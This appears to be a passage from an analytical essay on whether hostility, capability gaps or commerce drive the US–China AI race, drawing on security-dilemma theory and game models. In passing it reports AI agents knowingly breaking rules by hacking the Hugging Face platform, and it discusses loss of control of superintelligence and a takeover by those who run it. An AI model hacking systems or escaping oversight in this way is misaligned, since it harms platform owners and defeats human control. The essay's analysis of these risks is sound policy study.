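American statements about AI show opposition to China's success more than an expectation of harm. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips and had to keep as large a lead as possible. Under that policy, any Chinese progress that narrows the lead counts as a loss for the United States, even if it does Americans no direct harm. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made unchallenged global technological dominance a matter of national security.

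Chinese leaders have spoken more about expecting harm. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing China. China's 2017 plan to become a world centre of AI innovation by 2030 is weaker evidence of hostility, because a country could have the same ambition without an enemy.

Recent American strategy documents are milder than the hostility explanation might suggest. Echevarria notes that the 2025 National Security Strategy treats China as an economic competitor, and that the 2026 National Defense Strategy describes it as a rising economic and military challenger. He thinks both understate the problem. He considers China, Russia and Iran to be America's three current rivals, and argues that rivals give priority to weakening each other. Official language may be a poor measure of hostility, since governments choose it partly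 for diplomatic effect.

U.S. actions are more revealing. Global dominance would mean being ahead of Britain and Canada too, but the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and not to them. This difference is good evidence that hostility affects efforts to maintain a lead. It is weaker evidence about racing in general, since Britain and Canada are far behind.

Chip manufacturing is a better test because the United States is behind its friends. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. The United States has subsidised its own chip factories, largely because it fears that China might attack or blockade Taiwan. It has asked the Dutch government to help keep ASML's machines from China, but it has not treated the Dutch lead as a danger. If a Chinese company had ASML's monopoly,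 the gap would be the same size, but the American government would almost certainly treat it as an emergency.

### Whether governments can know each other's intentions

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist who explains international politics mainly by power, would consider this reliance on friends unwise. Mearsheimer (2010) argues that states can never be certain of each other's intentions. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014), he adds that nobody can know who will direct Chinese foreign policy in the future or what they will want. China's neighbours therefore focus mainly on its capabilities.

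Rosato (2015), in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, explains why it is hard for governments to judge each other's intentions. Only a few people know a government's plans for using force, and they may have reason to lie. An aggressor wants to seem peaceful, and a peaceful state may want to seem fierce to deter attack. Knowing a state's goals does not help much, since a state that wants only security may seek it by destroying its rivals. Large arms cuts would be more convincing than words, but governments rarely make them because doing so could leave the country vulnerable. Even a correct judgement can become outdated when leaders or circumstances change.

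Rosato also doubts that states can show peaceful intentions by buying defensive weapons, because governments have been unable to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. This problem is probably worse with AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own power grid or attack another country's.

Wendt accepts that states cannot be certain of each other's intentions, but argues that "possibility is not probability". He gives the example of walking to class even though he cannot be certain he will arrive safely. No government can prepare equally for every possible attack, so it has to decide which are likely. If governments ranked possible attackers by strength alone, Canada would have to plan mainly for an American invasion.

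Governments distinguish between equally capable neighbours. Italy is at least as rich as Turkey, has comparable armed forces and invaded Greece in 1940. Yet Greek governments have armed against Turkey and not against Italy. All three are in NATO, so the alliance cannot explain the difference. Geography explains part of it, because many Greek islands lie just off the Turkish coast. But nearness matters largely because Greece and Turkey dispute control of the sea and air around those islands.

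Mearsheimer's own account of China also gives a role to behaviour. He writes that China caused little fear among its neighbours before 2009, but that they have increasingly seen it as a threat since it became involved in several territorial disputes. China's economy and armed forces had already been growing for decades, so the disputes are at least as natural an explanation for the change as its capabilities reaching some alarming level.

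American policy raises a similar difficulty. RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022) quotes Mearsheimer as saying that helping China grow from the 1980s to the 2000s may have been the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history. If so, the United States did not act as a prudent state would under his theory. He could answer that it felt safe because it was so far ahead. But a theory of what governments ought to do cannot explain why they race unless they follow it.

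Rosato challenges the assumption that friendly states trust each other, and his later book argues that Britain and the United States still mistrusted each other during their reconciliation around 1900. If he is right, the United States overtook Britain peacefully without full trust between them. However, Britain responded differently to the growing American navy than to the German one, so the degree of mistrust still seems to have mattered.

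Intelligence agencies and political leaders may judge an adversary's intentions differently. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* examined British assessments of Nazi Germany and American assessments of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. She found that intelligence agencies relied mainly on military capabilities, while political leaders gave more weight to personal impressions and vivid events. Mearsheimer's description may therefore fit the agencies better than the leaders who decide whether to race.

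Yarhi-Milo also discusses the theory that states infer a rival's intentions from changes in its arms. If they do, a closing capability gap could create hostility, and both explanations would be partly right.

### Whether to race and how hard

The two explanations are compatible if hostility determines whether states race and the capability gap determines how hard they race. This would explain why Britain and France do not race each other, while hostile states sometimes race hard and sometimes barely race.

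The laggard's choice complicates this division, because hostility changes its decision only when the gap is intermediate. When the gap is small and the laggard has a 40 per cent chance of winning, it would compete even against a friend, provided that only one side can have the prize, because the chance is worth 4 and competing costs 3. When the gap is large and its chance is 5 per cent, it would quit even if it were certain that defeat would cost it 40. At an intermediate gap, with a 10 per cent chance, its decision depends on how much it fears the winner.

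Hostility can also affect how states race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, the laggard avoids risky deployment unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. In that case, catching up reduces the shared risk because the laggard no longer needs to gamble.

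Very hostile states sometimes keep racing even when they are far behind, by seeking a weapon that could make up for their weakness elsewhere. Colaresi and colleagues describe how Pakistan lost a war to India in 1971 and is thought to have sought nuclear weapons as an equaliser. India's overall lead kept growing, but Pakistan did not give up. North Korea likewise tried to build nuclear weapons while its economy deteriorated and South Korea's grew.

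Ecuador took a different course. It had lost a war to Peru in 1941 and resented the result, and when the two fought again in 1995 it was better prepared than before. But its leaders knew Peru was still stronger, and they were open to negotiation. By 1999 the two countries had agreed on a compromise that gave Peru the border it wanted and Ecuador access to the Amazon Basin. Colaresi and colleagues suggest it probably helped that Ecuadorians felt they had fought well enough to avenge 1941.

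## The case that insecurity drives racing even without hostility

Even without a quarrel such as Ecuador and Peru's over land, two states may arm against each other because neither can be sure that the other will stay peaceful. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). States have no government above them to stop an attack, so each one acquires power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less safe and do the same.

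Jervis developed the idea into a theory of when the dilemma is severe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but such a fleet could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany built its navy against Britain, but he thinks the British often forgot that their own fleet threatened German trade and colonies.

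Jervis argues that the security dilemma depends most on how much a state would suffer if it held back while its rival armed. In the American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two groups could have agreed about how hostile the Soviet Union was and still disagreed about whether to race.

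Hostility still plays some part in this argument. Jervis points out that being exploited does a state less harm when the two states have similar cultures or compatible ideologies, because defeat would change less.

### Jervis's four cases

Jervis argues that how severe the security dilemma is depends on two things. One is the offence–defence balance, which he measures partly by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The other is whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

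Suppose each of two peaceful states needs 10 units of arms against other dangers. If offensive and defensive forces look alike, each must also offset everything the other has. If half a unit is enough to offset one of the other's units, both settle at 20. If it takes 1.2 units, no level is enough for both, and they arm without limit. This is the same runaway race Richardson described, but here the technology causes it. If offensive and defensive forces look different, each state can see that the other has bought only defensive forces, and both can stay at 10.

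| | Forces look alike | Forces look different |
|---|---|---|
| Offence has the advantage (1.2 units offset one) | Arms rise without limit. Jervis calls this case doubly dangerous. | Both stay at 10, but each unit that an aggressor adds costs its neighbour 1.2. |
| Defence has the advantage (0.5 units offset one) | Both settle at 20. The dilemma exists, but both can be reasonably safe. | Both stay at 10, and each unit that an aggressor adds costs its neighbour 0.5. Jervis calls this case doubly stable. |

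When attack is easy but offensive and defensive forces look different, peaceful states at least get a warning, because an aggressor has to buy weapons that a peaceful state wouldn't. But if the offensive advantage is large enough, even a peaceful state may decide to strike first.

The distinction between offense and defense is less obvious with nuclear weapons. In 1978, missile submarines were defensive in Jervis's sense, because their missiles could punish an attacker but were not accurate enough to disarm one. A shield over a country's cities is offensive, because the country could then attack without fearing retaliation.

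### When arming makes a state safer

Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) explains why arming can be a mistake even for a state that cares only about its own safety. The new weapons help the state directly, but the rival may respond with weapons that cancel the gain. A frightened rival is also harder to deter because it has more reason to expand for its own protection. The rival may also become more suspicious of the state's motives, since a greedy state would have bought the same weapons.

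Arming is rational when the direct gain outweighs these losses. This is most likely when attack is easy, because restraint is then dangerous, or when the rival already assumes hostile intent, because there is then little trust to lose. On this account, the race may cause some of the hostility between racing states.

James Fearon thinks states can arm wastefully even without uncertainty about each other's motives. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) attributes the waste to the expense of deterrence, whereas the usual explanation is that peaceful states arm because each fears the other may want its territory. Arms make peace less attractive to the state that pays for them, so its rival needs more arms to deter it, which makes peace more expensive for the rival too.

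For example, suppose two states equally share something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. The winner would take everything and no longer need an army. A state that spends 5 on arms gets 45 from peace, so it will attack only if its chance of winning is above 65 per cent. If it spends 15, it gets 35 from peace and will attack if its chance is above 55 per cent.

If Fearon is right, openness will not end an arms race, because the two states may already understand each other perfectly. His argument seems to apply less to AI than to tanks, since companies can recover some of the cost of their models by selling access to them. It would apply more if governments started paying for large data centres that only their armed forces used.

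### Where frontier AI fits

Offensive and defensive uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart, because the same models serve commerce, defence and attack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss the consequences for inspections in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas military AI is so mixed up with civilian AI that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets.

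Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for AI in general but are more hopeful about superintelligence, AI that is far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They expect that building it would require the largest data centres, which rivals could see from above. But companies also build huge data centres for ordinary customers, and a satellite image does not show what the chips are computing. They acknowledge that control would become harder if better algorithms made it possible to build superintelligence in smaller data centres.

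Governments also find it hard to judge a rival's progress, because laboratories keep some models private and even released models are harder to compare than fleets. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors are already neglecting safety and security. Kreps's proposal would be difficult to carry out, because a competitor that hopes to win by surprise has little reason to be open.

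The possibility of a decisive advantage makes the potential harm from being exploited enormous. This possibility has the same effect as an offensive advantage, even if most uses of AI help defenders. Katzke and Futerman say that such an advantage would require a very rapid jump in military capability, since rivals could otherwise catch up or interfere in time. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

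In his contribution to the collection, Fearon doubts that AGI could enable a strike that destroys all of a rival's nuclear forces. The attacker could never rehearse such a strike, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep key systems off any network. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state could lose the AI race and still be safe from invasion. Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe, even if they are wrong. The United States and China are therefore in the doubly dangerous case if their leaders expect a decisive advantage, and in the milder one below it if they trust their nuclear forces.

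### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

Some analysts expect AI to help attackers by making it easier to invent biological weapons or find missile submarines. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of ground invasions and hacking to show that growing investment by both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender. On land, a few soldiers cannot guard a long border, so larger armies at first give an attacker more chances to break through gaps in the defence. The gaps disappear once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border.

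A small example shows how this could work with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, both sides search equally well, and an attacker needs to find just one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side has a 5 per cent chance of finding each flaw, the attacker succeeds 39 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, the attacker succeeds 94 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent the figure drops to 9 per cent.

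AI-driven cyber defence could therefore eventually make countries safer, though the transition may be very dangerous. The benefit also depends on people installing the fixes. A hospital that takes three months to update its computers gains little when a flaw is found early, and the published fix may show attackers where to look. Companies also keep writing new software with new flaws.

The capability gap also affects whether an attack succeeds. If the attacker finds 99 per cent of the flaws and the defender finds 50 per cent, an attack almost always succeeds. If the figures are reversed, it succeeds about 5 per cent of the time. A laggard in AI may therefore feel insecure simply because it is behind, even if the technology favours defence when both sides are equally capable.

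### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think an AI race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, works out when an AI race is one. In its model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B.

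If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, less than a half. Any acceleration harms both countries by an amount c, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

When its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but bears the shared cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, if it is smaller. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 20, so a shared cost of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma and one of 30 a trust dilemma. The last column gives Katzke and Futerman's own illustrative payoffs.

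| What happens | Abraham and colleagues, c = 10 | Abraham and colleagues, c = 30 | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| This country races alone | 70 | 50 | 2 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 | 1 |
| This country holds back alone | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ only in whether a country prefers racing alone or mutual restraint. An agreement needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that knows its rival is complying still wants to cheat. In a trust dilemma, a government will comply if it is sufficiently confident that its rival will.

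How confident a government must be that its rival will hold back depends on the payoffs. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. That supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect. With the numbers in the middle column, which also describe a trust dilemma, the chance must be above two in three.

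Katzke and Futerman rank mutual restraint so highly because they think the usual case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival such as China might attack the United States' data centres if it saw that the United States was about to succeed. China might not attack if it did not understand the danger, but then it would not be racing. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work. China might also hold off if it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety.

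A state that avoided war could still lose control of an AI system stronger than any army. If it kept control, the few people running the system could use it to overthrow their own government. That danger may not deter the people deciding whether to race, since they might expect to be the ones running the system.

Under either reading, a country has no reason to hold back once its rival is racing. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this is because one racer is enough to cause the whole shared cost, so a second adds nothing to it. If a second racer added more than 20 to that cost, a country with the payoffs above would do better to hold back while its rival raced.

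They also consider a version in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn money from ordinary AI until then. With c = 10 and each country committed to a fixed policy, mutual restraint is stable only if holding back earns more than 1.1 extra per round when AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in a round, and more than 10 extra when the chance is 50 per cent. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI approaches. It may be impossible if the faster developer also earns more, as seems likely in a competitive market. If the countries can punish cheating and AGI is a long way off, restraint can last, provided it earns them more than mutual racing would.

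*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how high the risk of losing control of AI must be for the race to stop being a prisoner's dilemma. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing while the other side holds back beats mutual restraint only when the chance of losing control is below 10 per cent. If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent.

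In the post's model, how bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect which game the countries are in, because mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. It does affect this in Abraham and colleagues' model in the RAND report, where A − B is the difference between winning and losing. Mutual restraint there means that both countries continue at a slower pace, and one of them still comes second. Fear of losing therefore helps determine which game the countries are in when restraint means pacing, which slows development so that safety work can keep up, but not when it means a complete halt.

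Fear of the rival still makes a halt harder. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 per cent and the harm is nine times the value of winning. If losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, each government must be at least 44 per cent sure that the other is holding back before it is better off doing the same. If losing is three times as bad, it must be at least 62 per cent sure. Hostility would therefore increase the trust needed for a halt, and it would also make the governments trust each other less.

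Both models assume that the two governments agree about the danger. If one puts the chance of losing control at 2 per cent and the other at 20, the first will want to race whatever the second does. If the second knows this, it will race too. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. But a risk that only one side believes in would do little to create those conditions.

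### Whether talk of a race could start one

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the security dilemma to American policy. They argue that a country that races could lose to its rival, provoke a war or lose control of the technology. The first two dangers are familiar from older arms races, but they say the third changes the problem because a rival gains nothing by winning with a system it can't control.

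The argument about war depends partly on AI capabilities being hard to measure. Two governments may reach different conclusions about who is stronger, and both may go into a crisis expecting to win. One might not know that the other has already broken into its networks. Fear of an AI-enabled first strike could also make leaders quick to attack, even if such a strike were impossible.

They are less sure that a state would attack only to stop a rival's AI programme, because leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction and the two countries furthest ahead in AI both have nuclear weapons. Clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself would make an attack more likely. In discussing loss of control, they point to AI systems that already knowingly break rules, such as the OpenAI agents that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026.

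Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They fear that Americans who insist it is racing will persuade it to start. Words can feed the security dilemma as weapons do, since Chinese leaders may take American talk of dominance as evidence of what the United States would do with a lead. The qualification "in public" matters because a secret Chinese effort would look much the same from outside as no effort, at least at first, and misjudging it could badly harm the United States.

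One recommendation is that the United States share methods for making AI safe, even without an agreement. The United States did something similar during the Cold War by giving the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits from its rival losing control of superintelligence. But some safety methods may also make models more useful, and a government that fears being overtaken might hesitate to share those.

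### States that want dominance

All these arguments are weaker if one of the states wants dominance rather than safety. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first, but they also quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2024 called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official could reasonably take that as a threat, whatever Amodei's reasons. And if Mearsheimer is right that the strongest state is the safest, even a state that wants only safety will seek dominance.

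If a state can be safe without being ahead, its behaviour should indicate whether it wants safety or dominance. A state that wants safety should slow down if it can verify that its rival has done so, and should accept inspections that limit its own programme, while one that wants dominance should keep going. An offer to stop is better evidence of motive when it comes from the leader, because a state that is behind would like the leader to stop whichever motive it has. Spending on cyber defence also suggests that a state wants safety if the government uses its models to repair software that its rivals depend on too, since a state that planned to attack those rivals would rather leave the flaws in place.

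How much a state arms is a poor guide to its motives. In a correction to the 2018 article, Fearon notes that when one state comes to value territory more, the other tends to arm more. The state that arms most may therefore be responding to a greedier neighbour.

Some American decisions do not fit either motive well. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, and has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that was frightened or bent on dominance would probably have kept the chips from China, but Nvidia had a lot to gain from selling them.

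## The case that commerce and domestic politics matter more than either

Nvidia wants to sell chips to China for commercial reasons, and some people think such reasons explain most of the AI race. In their view, American companies compete mainly with each other and would be building data centres almost as fast if China had no AI industry.

### American companies and their nearest competitors

Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution in Washington, says in *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that competition among American laboratories to reach AGI first drives their spending on chips and data centres. He cites estimates that put this spending at a trillion dollars or more in 2027. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, agree that there is a race to AGI, but say American companies are racing each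 other and using China as a justification.

The size of American companies' spending supports this view. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in total that year. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion over three years. On average, each American company would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. A company that wanted only to stay ahead of Alibaba could probably spend less.

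The commercial explanation is partly the capability-gap explanation applied to companies instead of countries. If an American laboratory's closest competitor is another American laboratory, patent-race theory predicts that both will race, however far behind China is. Under the commercial explanation, capability gaps between companies can still drive the race, though the gap between the two countries doesn't matter much.

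David Edelman, a former Obama administration official who also took part in the Brookings discussion, said most of the money companies are spending comes from the advertising and other revenue of established technology companies, and some from pension funds. He warned that finishing the planned data centres depends on the stock market staying strong.

### What companies gain from a foreign rival

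Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have invoked competition with China to win contracts and avoid regulation. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.

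Politicians have adopted similar language. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values, and that several senators then took up the idea. This is only weak evidence that the companies persuaded the senators, since they may already have held that view. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator who both spoke of beating China at a May 2025 hearing where Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down".

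Companies draw opposite conclusions about how America should compete with China on AI. Anthropic has called for tighter chip controls to stop China from building powerful AI first. Nvidia, which loses sales to such controls, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, but people who profit from a warning may still believe it and may be right.

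The effect of the lobbying is also hard to judge. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used.

### Bureaucracies, contractors and elections

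Scholars found similar pressures behind older weapons programmes. President Eisenhower warned in 1961 about the influence of a "military-industrial complex", and political scientists later tried to explain how it worked. James Kurth observed in the early 1970s that when a major American aerospace production line was about to run out of work, the government tended to give it a new contract, often for a similar product. The timing of these contracts depended more on the production line's need for work than on Soviet actions.

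Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) explains how such groups get their way even when the country as a whole loses. Each group gains a lot from its favourite programme, while the cost to each taxpayer is small. The groups can also support each other's programmes. In imperial Germany, landowners accepted the fleet that industrialists wanted in return for tariffs on imported grain. Citing Snyder, Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying to past cases where groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies are well placed to exaggerate such threats because governments rely on them for much of their information about the technology.

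Elections can add to the pressure. A candidate risks little by overstating a rival's strength. In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned on a missile gap that did not exist. In AI, a political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it says would help China gain AI superiority. But domestic politics can slow AI down too. Edelman notes that AI polls badly with Americans and that many communities are trying to keep data centres out.

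Bureaucracies may cut safety without any foreign pressure. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The programme carried out 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

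AI companies depend less on government orders than older arms contractors did. A shipyard that built only warships needed the government to keep buying them. AI companies sell mostly to private customers, so they mainly need the government to approve their data centres and leave them alone. The defence firms Palantir and Scale AI are more like the older contractors. Both pushed for a larger military AI budget to counter China while winning large Pentagon contracts.

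### Whether AI competition is an arms race

Scharre's main argument is that military AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's (1979) definition, which requires the military spending of two or more countries to grow abnormally fast at the same time because of military competition between them, not domestic forces. Military spending normally grows by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by as much as 25. At 5 per cent, spending doubles in about 14 years, while at 20 per cent it doubles in less than four.

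Bloomberg Government estimated that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its defence budget. Doubling that sum would have raised the budget by less than 1 per cent.

Whether AI spending is growing fast enough to count as an arms race depends on what one includes. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31 per cent a year, fast enough for an arms race if AI is considered separately, but the extra billion hardly affects total military spending. Including private investment would make the total far larger, since four companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, close to the entire American defence budget of 2020. Scharre leaves private money out because most of it does not pay for weapons. However, a government can also race by encouraging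 civilian AI that its armed forces will use later.

Wallace's definition, like Smith's, includes a cause, so spending driven by domestic forces is not an arms race, however fast it grows. Scharre still considers the competition a security dilemma, and he fears that armed forces that believe they are in a race will deploy AI before testing it properly.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) objects to the word "race" because leads in AI do not last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. The release still showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its competitors too.

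Others think the metaphor is accurate. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead might last if AI systems could improve themselves exponentially, but they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent such rapid improvement. Even if Arbel and Tokson are right, their argument is better evidence that governments should not race than that governments are not racing, since governments will race if they mistakenly believe there is a finish line.

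### How race talk could fulfil itself

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talk of a race from the risks of an actual race. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in 2025, arguing that the story of an American–Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). The danger is that governments will make it true by acting on it.

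The trust dilemma shows how this might happen. In one version of the RAND model, a government holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If talk of a race cut its confidence from 70 to 60 per cent, it would start racing, even though neither country's technology or aims had changed.

Chips are probably the clearest real example. In 2014 China set a goal of becoming a leader in all major parts of the chip industry by 2030, but Chan says American restrictions under Trump and then Biden turned this into an urgent national effort. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41 per cent. China was reacting to the restrictions rather than to talk of a race, though such talk had helped to justify them.

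Race talk can also weaken people who favour caution. Transformer reports that the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan during a 2025 conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

A self-fulfilling prediction is hard to tell from a correct one, because in both cases the talk comes before the race. American race talk was also partly a response to real events. Transformer traces it to China's 2017 AI plan, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged at the time that the rhetoric reflected actual changes in strategy. Whether the race began as a fiction therefore depends largely on what China was trying to do.

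### American and Chinese goals

Chan says that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, including in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not trying to reach AGI. American laboratories concentrate on building the most capable model, while Chinese developers put more effort into making models cheap, getting people to use them and connecting them to machines.

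Many Chinese models save computing power by using only part of their network for each piece of text and storing numbers less precisely. Chinese companies often publish their models for anyone to download, and Airbnb uses one from Alibaba for customer service. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots. Robots and other physical uses of AI are also a main target of a new $138 billion state investment fund.

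Transformer adds that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and that the government has not tried to bring the country's computing power under central control, as a serious state AGI project would require. However, China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring ways to develop general AI, and the heads of some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI.

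It is less clear whether China chose these goals or had to settle for them. Chan says Chinese laboratories emphasise efficiency largely because American export controls and a shortage of capital limit their computing power. If so, the difference in goals is partly a result of the rivalry, and it might shrink if China could make enough advanced chips. But Chan also credits government policy, and before the controls existed, China took a similar approach to the internet by spreading it widely through the economy.

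Countries can be in a race even if their goals differ. Edelman thinks a country gains power from AI mainly by spreading it through its economy. If he is right, China may be competing for the more important prize. He also thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in China than in the United States, where he believes politicians use it mostly to justify what they already wanted to do. China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially in chips, which amounts to racing even if the goal is not AGI.

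### What the commercial explanation predicts

If commerce drives AI, spending should rise and fall with expected profits and the cost of capital. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and should earn 12 a year. Investors who require 10 a year will pay for it, and investors who require 15 will not, whatever China is doing. A government that valued the data centre at another 4 a year for national security could make up the difference with a subsidy. A fall in the stock market would be a useful test. We would expect companies to cancel projects and governments mostly to let them if commerce matters most, but governments to replace much of the lost money if rivalry between states matters most.

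The explanation also predicts that American companies would keep spending if Chinese laboratories fell three years behind or the two governments settled their disputes, because the companies would still be competing with each other. The other explanations predict that at least one of these changes would slow the race.

A strong American reaction to Chinese progress would not by itself show that hostility was the cause. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Meta might have done the same if DeepSeek had been Canadian, because a cheap and capable competitor threatens Meta's business.

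### Decisions that only governments can make

The main reply to the commercial explanation is that governments control much of what companies can do and often act for strategic reasons. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes an American policy of helping domestic companies pursue AGI while slowing China with the export controls of October 2022. Commercial interests cannot easily explain those controls, which cost American chipmakers sales in a large market. According to Transformer, one of the officials behind them, Jason Matheny, had previously researched existential risk at Oxford.

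Some evidence also suggests that the officials meant what they said. Axios journalists found that senior Biden administration officials kept returning to China in background conversations and were unusually blunt about wanting to stop it from getting ahead. If race talk were only for show, officials would be expected to talk about China less in private. This evidence is not conclusive, since officials who brief journalists are usually trying to persuade someone.

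Strategic fears also affect how much risk governments accept. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully share its users' goals. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Both men may be repeating arguments that suit the industry, but a defence secretary who believes them can put untested systems into military service even if no company gains a customer.

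A company that slows down alone will lose customers to its competitors. A law could slow all American companies together, but a government that fears China is unlikely to pass one. Companies might therefore race mainly for profit but still be unable to stop because of the rivalry between states. In that case, better relations with China might hardly reduce spending on data centres, but would make it easier to require companies to test their models before releasing them.

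## How gap and hostility combine in formal models

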